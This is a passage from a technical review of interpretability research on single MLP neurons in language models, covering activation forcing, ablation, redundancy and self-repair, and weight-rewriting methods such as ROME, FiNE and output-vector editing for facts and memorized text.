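Other searches found no neuron that reliably produced the intended behaviour. Liu forced 1,200 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, looking for one that would make the model answer in JSON, a structured data format, and then scored 57,344 neurons by how much they favoured an opening bracket. Some produced the bracket, but none led to valid JSON on most prompts. A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. The best candidate produced descending order on 2 of 12 lists. Both began with their largest number, and pushing many unrelated neurons also produced descending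 order on them.

### Predicting the outcome in advance

Liu also tested whether the framework could predict results for neurons that had not been used to develop it. These were 15 neurons from five models, all related to refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests. Before changing any of them, Liu wrote down the alignment at which the text should collapse for each neuron and whether that neuron should be able to control refusal.

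The predicted collapse points were off by 0.14 on average, or about 0.07 excluding the last fifth of each model's layers. The yes-or-no predictions were right for 11 of the 15 neurons, only one more than if Liu had predicted success every time, so Liu treats the collapse points as the main result.

The predictions for individual neurons are also less impressive than they look. Using the families' average collapse doses instead (0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron, 0.30 for every Gemma neuron) gives the same average error, 0.14, on the 14 neurons for which Liu published a predicted collapse point. So the test supports the rule of thumb that text collapses at about 1.5 budgets outside Gemma, but it doesn't show that the more detailed predictions add anything.

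An error of 0.14 can also be a large error in dose, because alignment changes slowly near the top of its range. An alignment of 0.69 corresponds to about one budget and 0.97 to about four. An experimenter who aims just below the predicted collapse point could easily overshoot.

Liu counts all four wrong verdicts as consistent with the law. Two of these neurons never changed the behaviour at any dose that left the text coherent. Under rules Liu set in advance, such a neuron has no flip point to compare with the collapse point. This definition is reasonable, but it leaves few results that could contradict the law.

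### How control fails

Sometimes the text falls apart before the behaviour changes. In Gemma-3-4B, even adding the write vector directly to the residual stream fails to change the behaviour Liu tested, because the text falls apart first, at an alignment of about 0.30.

A neuron can also be too near the end of the network to change the behaviour. The two neurons that never changed it were roughly 90% of the way through their models. Liu attributes this to too few layers remaining to turn the neuron's output into a different behaviour. A late neuron can still raise or lower particular tokens directly, but these behaviours seem to need more processing.

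The remaining obstacle is specific to the architecture of Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, which normalise the output of the feed-forward layer before adding it to the residual stream. In most models, doubling a neuron's activation doubles its contribution. With the extra normalisation, a very high activation makes the neuron dominate the layer's output, but the model then scales that output back to a roughly fixed length c. However hard one forces the neuron, its alignment can't exceed about

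c / √(‖r‖² + c²)

If c is a fifth of the stream's length, the limit on alignment is 0.20. In Gemma-3-4B, Liu set four neurons to values as extreme as 80 and −80, and the alignment never exceeded 0.19. The text stayed coherent throughout because the push was never large enough to damage it.

This limit could explain why forcing a single neuron fails in Gemma, but it wouldn't explain the same failure in Llama or Qwen. That matters for a later experiment on identity in a Gemma model. The limit applies only to forcing, so it can't explain a failure to find any effect from removing a neuron.

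### Why gradients miss some of these neurons

A gradient gives the effect of an infinitesimal change, and these flips happen a long way from there. Suppose the margin between the new behaviour and the old one depends on the alignment c as

M(c) = −2 + 25c²

The slope is zero at c = 0, so a gradient method gives the neuron a score of zero. The margin is −1.75 at c = 0.1, where the model still behaves as before, and +0.25 at c = 0.3, where the behaviour has flipped.

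Liu argues that many effective neurons rank low by gradient because their write vectors point away from the directions that directly favour the new output. Later layers turn a push on such a neuron into a different behaviour only once the push is large enough. In a set of 61 neurons, the one that turns addition into multiplication ranked last by gradient. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent of its model.

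Gradient scores also tend to be higher for neurons with long write vectors. The longer a neuron's write vector, the lower the activation at which the text breaks down.

In one comparison on Qwen2.5-3B, the 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of four neurons already known to control a behaviour. A screen based on contrasting prompts, followed by a filter for neurons likely to cause collapse, found all four. This comparison may favour the screen, because Liu usually found such neurons with contrasting prompts. In a more independent test, the screen's best neuron changed the behaviour on 20 of 24 prompts, compared with 6 for the best neuron found by gradient.

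Liu tested only the plain gradient for the next token. Integrated gradients may do better, but they would probably have the same problem, because the usual path runs from zero to the neuron's natural activation and never reaches the larger values that cause the flip. Curvature isn't a useful substitute either. When Liu ranked 200 neurons by it, the top ones had no effect on the arithmetic operation.

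Gradients can still be accurate about a neuron's normal role. A neuron that matters only at several times its usual activation may contribute almost nothing in ordinary text, and a low score is then correct. The gradient is misleading when used to choose which neurons are worth forcing.

### Facts may not behave like languages

Liu did not test the law on stored facts or on what a model says about itself. The behaviours that flip are ones the model can already perform on almost any prompt, such as writing Chinese or multiplying. Making a model name Rome as the capital of France is different because Rome has to beat every other answer to that question, while answers about Italy and Germany stay the same. This may not happen at an alignment of 0.3, or at all before the text collapses.

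*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026), an earlier study with the same lead author, gives some reason for doubt. It tested groups of neurons and whole directions in the residual stream of Qwen3-4B. Removing 50 neurons associated with language choice had no effect, but adding a "Chinese" direction to the stream switched the language on 99.1% of 580 prompts. Neither method worked for factual recall. Even removing 200 neurons associated with recall changed at most one of 16 answers.

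Liu and colleagues' method of choosing neurons limits what can be concluded about facts. Their contrastive score counts only direct effects, and all 50 factual neurons were in the last two of the model's 36 layers, where the model has probably already retrieved the fact. The score would have missed an entity cell in layer 2, which acts almost entirely through later layers. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that late neurons or one simple direction can control facts, but it has little bearing on early neurons that identify an entity.

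### Units whose loss damages everything

A model's stated facts can also change because the model has stopped working. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of units whose removal would wreck the output, and found that 3 to 45 units were enough. Removing ten from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 9.75 to about 96,000. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, removing three to seven units reduced scores to zero on all seven benchmarks, which included tests of coding, mathematics and factual questions.

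Most of these units are in the down-projection, so they aren't MLP neurons in the sense of hidden units with their own write vectors. Each appears to be one entry of a layer's output, to which every neuron in the layer contributes. Units in the gate and up projections are closer to single neurons, and the damage was much smaller when Qin and colleagues removed the ten highest-ranked of these. Perplexity rose from 13.5 to 16.5 in a three-billion-parameter Llama model and from 17.9 to 73.6 in a one-billion-parameter one.

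No unit was critical by itself. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the search found a set of four units. Removing any one of them raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million. Qin and colleagues suggest that the remaining units can partly compensate until the last one is removed.

In one factual example, they asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France and removed its three critical units one after another. "Paris" remained the top answer with one unit removed (probability 0.74) and with two removed (0.46). With all three removed, its probability fell to 0.000005 and it dropped to 30,698th place.

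The model also lost every other answer and the ability to write sentences, so the fall in the probability of "Paris" on this prompt is not evidence that the three units store or control what the model states about France's capital.

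## Why removing one neuron often changes nothing

Removing a neuron often leaves a model's answer unchanged, even when the neuron responds strongly to the subject of the question. The simplest explanation is that the neuron has nothing to do with the answer, which is true of most neurons on any given prompt. But a neuron that does contribute can also give a null result, for at least three reasons:

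- The fact is spread over many neurons, and each adds so little that losing one hardly matters.
- Several routes through the network each suffice for the answer, so cutting one makes no difference.
- Later layers write something different once the neuron is gone, which makes up for some or all of the loss.

### Many small contributions

Suppose 40 neurons each add 0.1 to the margin between "Paris" and "Rome", for a total of 4.0. Removing one of them lowers the probability of Paris from 98.2% to 98.0%, while removing all 40 lowers it to 50%. A test that removes the neurons one at a time and counts changed answers would therefore find no effect for any of them.

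The Michael Jordan experiment was part of a larger project in which Nanda and colleagues tried to reverse-engineer factual recall neuron by neuron. They reduced the task to five MLP layers that turn an athlete's name into a sport, and still got the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes. These layers effectively act as a lookup table, but the team could not work out how the individual neurons implement it, and judged that the ambitious version of the project had mostly failed. Their difficulty is what one would expect if each fact is spread thinly across many neurons, though it doesn't prove this.

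The effects of larger parts of a model also add up in this way. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms whose contributions add together to favor the correct answer.

If many neurons write similar vectors, removing the direction they share should have a larger effect than removing any one neuron. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Removing the most active sparse-autoencoder feature from the residual stream after an MLP layer cut the correct answer's probability by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of zeroing one neuron. But removing the feature also removes whatever attention and earlier layers wrote in that direction, so MLP neurons may account for only part of the difference.

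In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) looked for facts in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, which has 3,072 neurons. For each of 160 factual prompts, Balogh added up the neurons' contributions and used that sum, without the rest of the residual stream, to rank the vocabulary. The correct answer ranked in the top ten for only 18 prompts. The layer did well where the context left few options, as in "300,000 km per", for which "second" ranked first. For the capital of France, "Paris" ranked 6,092nd. Balogh concludes that the layer mostly amplifies or suppresses candidates already in the residual stream and retrieves few facts itself.

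On 20 prompts, Balogh also zeroed the 20 neurons in this layer that scored highest by Dai and colleagues' method. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8 percentage points on average and fell noticeably on only one prompt. These neurons favoured common words such as "the", so removing them helped the factual answer. Removing a group of neurons may have little effect if some favour the answer and others oppose it, because their effects cancel.

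The test covers one layer of a very small model, GPT-2 Small. That layer is at the end of the network, where any retrieval should already have happened, so the results are weak evidence about early or middle layers. The full model ranked "Paris" only fifth on the France prompt, so the test also includes facts that the model would not have stated anyway.

### Routes that each suffice

Now imagine a model with two routes to "Paris", A and B, each equal to 1 when intact and 0 when removed. If either route is enough, the margin might be

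M = 3 × max(A, B) − 1

If the model needs both, it might be

M = 3 × min(A, B) − 1

| Removed | Margin if either is enough | Margin if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |
| A | 2 | −1 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| A and B | −1 | −1 |

When either route is enough, removing A or B alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the margin by 3. The single effects therefore add up to 0, although the joint effect is 3. When both routes are necessary, removing either one lowers the margin by 3, so the single effects add up to 6, twice the joint effect.

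*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a real group that resembles the first case. After "an", six neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B promote words that begin with a vowel. The researchers switched off almost all the other MLP neurons in those layers, then removed every subset of the six. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical.

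With all six neurons present, the divergence from the unmodified model was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. The strongest neuron, in layer 14, reduced the divergence to 0.68 by itself. Removing it still changed little because two of the others together reduced the divergence to about 0.2.

Not every group has this redundancy. In another group, which copies a name from earlier in the text, removing one neuron (L23:6134) raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A single neuron can therefore be critical to a behaviour, although both groups handle the form of the text or copying, not stored facts.

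*Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that separate sets of neurons can support the same fact, and that the model needs at least one set to be active to express it. If a fact has two such sets, removing a neuron from one of them should change little. The paper called these sets degenerate knowledge neurons, after a similar phenomenon in biological networks. Each set may also support other facts, so neither is just a spare copy. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extended the idea beyond pairs of neurons.

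Redundancy is hard to search for because neurons can be combined in so many ways. Qwen2.5-7B has about 141 billion pairs of neurons, and testing every pair on one prompt would take 45 years at 100 runs a second. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) instead preselected groups of 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

One of Yavuz's questions was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz ran the model on the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and copied the 12 neurons' activations into the run on the longer question, which changed the answer to Simba. In Qwen3-1.7B, copying four of the neurons was enough. Across similar questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the model's preference in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B,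 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

These forcing experiments show that different neurons can each disturb an answer, but not that different neurons can each preserve it. On average, a subset had only about 80% of the effect predicted from its members' separate effects. Yavuz found non-overlapping subsets more often when the model was less confident, in 13 of 15 cases with a starting margin below 4 but only 4 of 13 with a larger one, though the cut-off was chosen after seeing some of the data.

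### Alternative paths for the same fact

Whole layers can also be redundant. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process a name before the model can state a fact about it. They studied LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

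They first looked for the earliest layer at which the vectors for "Angela Merkel" held enough information for the model to answer "German". To test a layer, they copied its output at the name into every later layer, which prevented further processing of the name, and checked whether the model still gave that answer. On average, the vectors held enough information by layer 4.6 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen.

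Next they looked for layers they could skip. They passed the name's vectors directly from one layer to another and filled the layers in between with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary. They skipped as many layers as possible at each step, which left a short path that was enough to produce the answer.

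The paths averaged 5.9 steps in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the name's initial vectors as a step, so one layer was rarely enough. In Qwen, 79% of the paths were non-contiguous, meaning they skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in LLaMA.

When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, they found a different working path for 80% of LLaMA's prompts and 83% of Qwen's. These alternatives were longer, at about 9 to 10 steps, and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, joining the start of one path to the end of the other also produced a working path.

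The study removed no individual neurons, and each step includes a layer's attention as well as its MLP. The search also passed clean vectors directly to the deeper layers. This shows that those layers can compute the attribute, but if a neuron failed in an ordinary run, they would receive damaged vectors instead. Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model normally uses the deeper paths.

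### Later layers that compensate

If routes A and B are each sufficient, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In compensation, by contrast, removing one component changes another's output. McGrath and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 factual prompts and named it the Hydra effect. In one example, they replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and attention layer 20 then contributed more to the original answer.

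They also found that some late MLP layers normally lower the leading answer's score, but lower it less when an attention layer supporting that answer is removed. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout can't explain why the model tolerates losing a layer.

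Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested smaller components, single attention heads, on ordinary text in several model families. They defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it overshot and the model did better without the head.

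Perhaps 30% of the repair came from the final normalisation, which enlarges the remaining contributions when removing an attention head reduces the norm of the residual stream. A few MLP neurons, which differed between prompts, accounted for some of the rest. They normally erase part of what the head writes, and they erase less when the head is gone.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that later neurons oppose a neuron's effect even while it is active, rather than starting to compensate only once it is removed. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to a margin and a later neuron, which Ahmad and colleagues call a counterweight, always subtracts 60% of that, or 1.2. Without the first neuron, both the 2.0 and the subtraction disappear, so the margin falls by only 0.8.

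They tested this on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" MLP neurons had a large effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the strength λ of the core's true-or-false signal, with 1 as normal, 0 as no signal and −1 as the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict, and fitted a straight line:

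E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and a negative γ means the direction is a counterweight. The researchers tested 81 later directions, including MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. The fitted lines also predicted intermediate strengths left out of the fit. The researchers chose the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the high share of counterweights may not hold for other components.

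Their analysis also shows why setting a neuron to zero doesn't always remove its signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2, halfway between them. Setting the activation to 0 on a true statement moves it from 1 below neutral to 2 below, which doubles the signal for "true". On a false statement, it replaces the signal for "false" with a signal for "true" that is twice as strong.

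The core neurons are clear examples of single neurons that matter. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, swapping one neuron's activation between true and false statements reduced the gap between the model's verdicts on them by 53%. Swapping reverses the neuron's contribution to the gap, while removal only eliminates it, so removal would reduce the gap by about 26% if the effect is proportional to the change, which is still a lot for one neuron.

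### What a null result rules out

If removing a neuron doesn't change the output, then the output doesn't depend on the neuron keeping its usual activation, at least on the prompts tested and with the rest of the model intact. This rules out removing the neuron as a way to erase the fact, but it doesn't show that the neuron contributes nothing or that forcing its activation to other values would have no effect.

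If removing a neuron changes nothing, that doesn't by itself show that the neuron is redundant. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), a study of a modified MLP design, found that removing one interpretable unit changed predictions by less than 0.001 nats (a unit of information). The paper attributes this to redundancy, but removing an irrelevant unit would have just as little effect. Showing redundancy requires removing several candidate units together, or the direction they share, and finding that this does more damage than removing an equally large random set.

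Kadir, Hossain and colleagues faced this problem with attention heads in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026). They gave five models a record containing a website's domain name and IP address and asked for one or the other, so the models had to copy from the prompt rather than recall a fact. Their "neurons" were single dimensions of a head's output, not MLP neurons. They zeroed these one at a time and ranked them by how much the correct answer's log-probability fell.

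They then tested whether the top dimension's activation alone could detect that the model was retrieving such a record. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. In Qwen3.5-4B, one dimension scored 1.000, the same as the full set of selected heads. In Qwen3-8B, the best dimension scored 0.665, while the whole head scored 1.000. On records from another source, the single-dimension detectors fell below 0.5 in three of the five models, but the whole-head detectors stayed at 0.971 or above.

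The Qwen3-8B result suggests the information is spread across the head. But a detector measures what information can be read from an activation, which doesn't establish what the model would lose without it. Kadir and colleagues say removing dimensions together or in sequence could help distinguish a spread-out signal from several redundant copies.

A large effect from removing neurons together can also be misleading. Yavuz zeroed 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, and the margin on multiple-choice questions about capitals fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the original 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so although performance depended on these neurons, there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital.

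### Why injection can still work

Removing a neuron can have no effect even when forcing it on has a large one. In the example where either route is enough, removing A from an intact model leaves the margin at 2. If the prompt omits the name, both routes start at 0 and the margin is −1. Forcing A to 1 then raises the margin to 2, an increase of 3.

The entity-cell injections had this form, because the prompts left out the name and no intact route could counteract the injected neuron. Their success is therefore compatible with the model having several routes to the same entity.

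The size of the push can produce the same contrast when a fact is spread across many neurons. One of the 40 neurons that each add 0.1 would add 3.0 at 30 times its usual activation, if its effect stayed proportional. Large pushes may also exceed what later layers can offset. When Ahmad and colleagues pushed the core's signal past full reversal, the response of later components levelled off.

Removing each of 6,144 neurons in one layer of a Gemma 4 model, one at a time, did not change the model's stated identity. This result does not show whether forcing one neuron's activation to a chosen value would change it.

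## Rewriting the weights of one neuron

Removing a neuron or forcing its activation affects only one run of the model. Rewriting its weights changes the stored model, so the change remains in place for every later prompt. A rewrite also gives the experimenter less control, because the prompt determines how strongly the neuron activates, and the new weights have no effect if it doesn't activate.

### What can be changed

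A gated neuron has three sets of weights. Changing its row in W_gate or W_up alters which text activates it. Changing its column in W_down alters what it writes. If an edit adds Δ to the write vector d_i, the neuron's contribution at each token becomes

a_i(x) (d_i + Δ) = a_i(x) d_i + a_i(x) Δ

The second term is a push in the direction Δ that is present only when the neuron is active. Koltcov and colleagues therefore compare such an edit to a steering vector (a direction added to the residual stream to change behaviour) that is active only under certain conditions. Those conditions may be broader than intended. If a neuron responds both to pressing a button and to the news media, an edit meant for one will also affect the other.

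The simplest rewrite inverts the neuron by replacing d_i with −d_i. This changes the residual stream by −2a_i(x) d_i, twice as much as removing the neuron would. Reversing the sign of the neuron's row in W_up has the same effect.

An edit can also change both what a neuron detects and what it writes. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), strong language models edited the weights of weaker ones without gradients. The sparsest edits changed a few MLP neurons so that they wrote a useful vector in the right context. The edits carried over to other wordings only when the editing model had been told in advance that it would be scored on them.

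### Why ROME is not a single-neuron edit

ROME, the method behind the edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, replaces a layer's down-projection with

W_down + u kᵀ

so the write vector of neuron i changes by k_i u. A single-neuron edit is the special case in which every entry of k is zero except one. Both are "rank-one" updates, meaning that every column of the change is a multiple of the same vector, and this makes it easy to mistake one for the other. In LLaMA-2 7B, ROME changes all 11,008 write vectors in a layer, about 45 million weights, while a single write vector has 4,096.

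Yona and colleagues tried to change the name a model gives for Obama's spouse, but this wasn't a single-neuron edit either, because many neurons contribute to the vector they changed.

Rank-one pieces of a weight matrix may be better units than neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the matrices of a four-layer language model into such pieces, which need not correspond to individual neurons. They then edited some pieces by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

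### The first edits of write vectors

Dai and colleagues tried to update facts in BERT by changing the write vectors of about four knowledge neurons per fact. To limit damage to similar facts, they left out neurons that at least 10% of the facts with the same relation shared. To replace an old answer with a new one, they set

d_i′ = d_i − e_old + 8 e_new

where e_old and e_new are the stored vectors of the two words. Suppose these vectors are at right angles and both have squared length L. The edit then moves the direct push on the margin between the new and old answers by

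a_i (e_new − e_old) · (8 e_new − e_old) = 9 a_i L

BERT's answer changed for 48.5% of the facts, to the intended new answer for 34.4% and to some other word for 14.1%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. However, many of the random neurons were probably almost inactive on these prompts, so their new write vectors were multiplied by a number close to zero.

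Erasing a relation took more neurons. Dai and colleagues set to zero the write vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. When they erased people's work locations, BERT's perplexity on the correct answers rose from 58 to 140, and it rose by 10% on other relations. When they erased places of birth, it rose from 1,450 to 2,996, and by only 1% on other relations. But a perplexity of 1,450 corresponds to a typical probability below 0.1%, so BERT hardly expressed these birthplaces even before the edit.

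### Choosing a new write vector by least squares

Adding multiples of word vectors is crude because the vectors of different tokens overlap, so raising one token's score also changes others. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) looked for the write vector that changes one token's score while disturbing the rest as little as possible. They wanted to stop models from reproducing existing text, such as the continuation of "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a", rather than to change facts.

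Let W_U be the matrix whose columns are the stored token vectors (after subtracting their mean), and let u_s be the column for token s. At an activation of 1, the neuron's direct push on that token is u_s · d_i. The aim is to change this number by δ and leave the corresponding number for every other token alone. A write vector in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 4,096 entries, while W_U has 50,304 columns, so no exact solution exists in general. The method instead minimises the squared error

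‖W_Uᵀ Δ − δ 1_s‖²

where 1_s is a list with a 1 for token s and 0 for every other token. Setting the gradient to zero gives W_U W_Uᵀ Δ = δ u_s, and therefore

Δ = δ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_s

This achieves only part of the requested change. The fraction achieved is

c_s = u_sᵀ (W_U W_Uᵀ)⁻¹ u_s

which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the token. If W_U has full rank, these fractions add up to 4,096 over the whole vocabulary, so the average is 4,096 / 50,304, or about 8%.

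Because the edit achieves only a fraction c of the requested change, Hakimi and colleagues request far more than they need. To suppress a token that a neuron promotes, they request an opposite push 20 times as strong, which multiplies the neuron's original push on the token by 1 − 21c. With c = 0.03 the factor is 0.37, so the neuron still promotes the token, but less. With c = 0.20 the factor is −3.2, so the neuron now suppresses it. This resembles negative ablation, except that the edit is meant to reverse the neuron's effect on one token rather than its whole output.

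The results fit this arithmetic. Among passages edited at a single position, all 28 with a typical c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 with a typical c of at least 0.20.

### How well suppression and redirection worked

The main test used 634 continuations, each 20 tokens long, that OLMo-7B reproduced closely when given the preceding text. Hakimi and colleagues edited at either one position in the passage or several, chosen by how much suppression they expected from each edit relative to its size. They counted a continuation as still recoverable if any of 21 outputs, generated in several ways, closely matched the original.

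| Intervention | Average number of write-vector changes | Passages still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting at one position | 2.8 | 63.6% |
| Zeroing the same neurons | 2.8 | 86.9% |
| Rewriting random neurons | 2.8 | 99.8% |
| Rewriting at several positions, up to 5 changes | 5.0 | 24.5% |
| Zeroing the same neurons | 5.0 | 71.9% |
| Rewriting random neurons | 5.0 | 100% |
| Rewriting at several positions, up to 20 changes | 19.4 | 2.1% |

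Changing five of the 352,256 write vectors was enough to block about three quarters of the passages. Rewriting the neurons worked much better than zeroing them, as one would expect if other neurons also help produce the passage. Zeroing a neuron only removes its own contribution, while rewriting it can also counteract the contributions of the others.

The random neurons are a weak control because their edits match the others in number but not in size. The requested change is proportional to the neuron's existing effect on the token, so a random neuron that barely affects the token receives a tiny edit.

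Changing a stated fact requires redirection, in which the new write vector favours a chosen substitute. Hakimi and colleagues tried three substitutes with up to five changes each. Favouring the end-of-text token left 18% of passages recoverable, but largely because the model stopped writing within 20 tokens in 90% of cases. Favouring the model's second choice left 28% recoverable and produced repetitive text in 9% of cases. Favouring a row of asterisks left 99% recoverable. These figures measure whether the old passage disappeared, which is easier to achieve than making the model state a particular new answer.

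The side effects mostly affected the suppressed tokens. With up to five changes, accuracy on three general benchmarks moved by less than 0.4 percentage points. But in other sentences where the model had correctly predicted one of the tested tokens, 19% of the predictions became wrong with up to five changes, and 53% with up to 20. An edit that stops a model from writing "Paris" after one prompt could therefore barely change its score on a general benchmark, yet also stop it from writing "Paris" in other sentences where the word is correct.

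Edits also interfered with one another. After 50 passages, with up to five changes for each, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100 passages, the rise was between 1.5 and 108, depending on the order of the edits.

The method transferred poorly to other models. With up to five changes, 58% of passages could still be recovered in Llama 2 7B, 73% in the 360-million-parameter SmolLM and 90% in OLMo-1B.

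### Training the new write vectors

In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) edited facts with FiNE (Fine-grained Neuron-level Knowledge Editing). They scored each neuron by its direct push on the old answer, a_i e_t · d_i, and selected the top few for each token of that answer, about 20 neurons per fact. They then used gradient descent to learn a change to each selected neuron's write vector. The training rewarded the new answer, and penalised repeating it or changing the model's predictions within the prompt. They did not edit the last few layers, because doing so damaged the model's fluency.

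Pan and colleagues also asked about other properties of the same person or thing, where ROME tends to fail. After each method changed the actor Jean Smart's occupation to cello teacher, they asked LLaMA-2 where she was born. Its answer was a town in the Czech Republic after the ROME edit and Seattle, the correct answer, after the FiNE edit. The table compares the methods on a larger set of facts and includes a version of FiNE that trains random neurons instead of the selected ones.

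| Model | Method | New answer given | Answers about other relations unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | ROME | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-J | FiNE | 99.8% | 84.2% |
| GPT-J | FiNE, random neurons | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 98.7% | 49.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | FiNE | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | FiNE, random neurons | 98.9% | 89.4% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | ROME | 99.4% | 41.9% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | FiNE | 100% | 90.5% |
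| LLaMA-3 8B | FiNE, random neurons | 100% | 84.1% |

FiNE is clearly more specific than ROME, but in LLaMA-3, random neurons could be edited to produce all of the new facts. The choice of neurons mattered more when the question used another name for the subject. LLaMA-3 then gave the new answer in 90% of cases with the selected neurons and 79% with random ones. The difference was larger in GPT-J, at 91% against 61%.

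When Pan and colleagues confined the edits in LLaMA-2 to a single layer (5, 10, 15, 20 or 25), at least 99% succeeded whichever layer they chose. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the model stores the fact in the edited layer, since editing worked almost every time in all five.

Simple arithmetic shows why so many neurons will do. Let g = e_Rome − e_Paris, and suppose Rome needs to gain m logits on Paris. Ignoring later layers and the final normalisation, the change

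Δ = m g / (a_i ‖g‖²)

to the write vector of neuron i achieves this exactly, since a_i Δ · g = m. Any neuron that is active at the last token can therefore carry the edit, whatever it did before. A weakly active neuron needs a longer Δ. If m is 4 and ‖g‖ is 2, a neuron with an activation of 2 needs a change of length 1, while a neuron with an activation of 0.1 needs one of length 20.

FiNE's edits carried over only partly to facts that follow from the new one. After editing, LLaMA-2's score rose from 26.1% to 28.8% on questions whose answers should change as a logical consequence of the edit, and from 26.2% to 41.5% on questions that required reasoning with the new fact.

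### Training a neuron from scratch

In *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation*, Wan, Lao and colleagues (2025) added a new neuron to one feed-forward layer of a model. For each fact, they froze the rest of the model and trained the neuron's weights, which could take any value, until the model gave the desired answer. In GPT-J and Llama-3 8B, these weights are a read vector and a write vector of 4,096 numbers each.

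The team then trained a second network to generate weights for the added neuron from the text of a question. A small classifier first predicts whether the question concerns an edited fact. If it does, the system generates the weights and loads them into the neuron; otherwise, it sets the neuron's weights to zero.

With 1,024 edited facts, the three models tested gave the desired answer to 99.4% to 99.9% of the original questions. With 10,000 facts, they did so for 95% to 99%. A single neuron can therefore make nearly any one of these edits, but each question gets its own weights, so no neuron with fixed weights made thousands of them.

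Success also depended on the layer and on how the question was worded. The researchers chose layer 29 in Phi-2, layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 14 in Llama-3 after finding that some layers worked much worse than others. The models gave the desired answer to 80% to 84% of rephrased questions with 1,024 facts, and to 60% to 62% with 10,000.

The classifier prevents many changes to unrelated answers. When Wan and colleagues left it out, so that the system generated weights for every question, Phi-2's answers to unrelated questions stayed the same in only 54% of cases, compared with 89% with the classifier.

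The added neuron shows that a neuron can override a model's answer without having stored the old one. Before training, it contained nothing about the fact, and training did not change the model's own record of the old answer, wherever that was. The new neuron only had to activate on the question and affect the output strongly enough to override the existing answer. An existing neuron can do the same after its weights are rewritten, so a successful rewrite does not show that the neuron held the old fact. Evidence for that has to come from the neuron's behaviour before the rewrite.

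### Inverting one neuron to stop repetition

When a user asks for a long factual list, such as the 151 original Pokémon, Google's Gemma 4 models often repeat the same lines or fill the rest of the list with a single name. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) searches for small weight edits that stop this. It ranks neurons by attribution, then tests zeroing, inverting or amplifying the top candidates while the model writes full answers.

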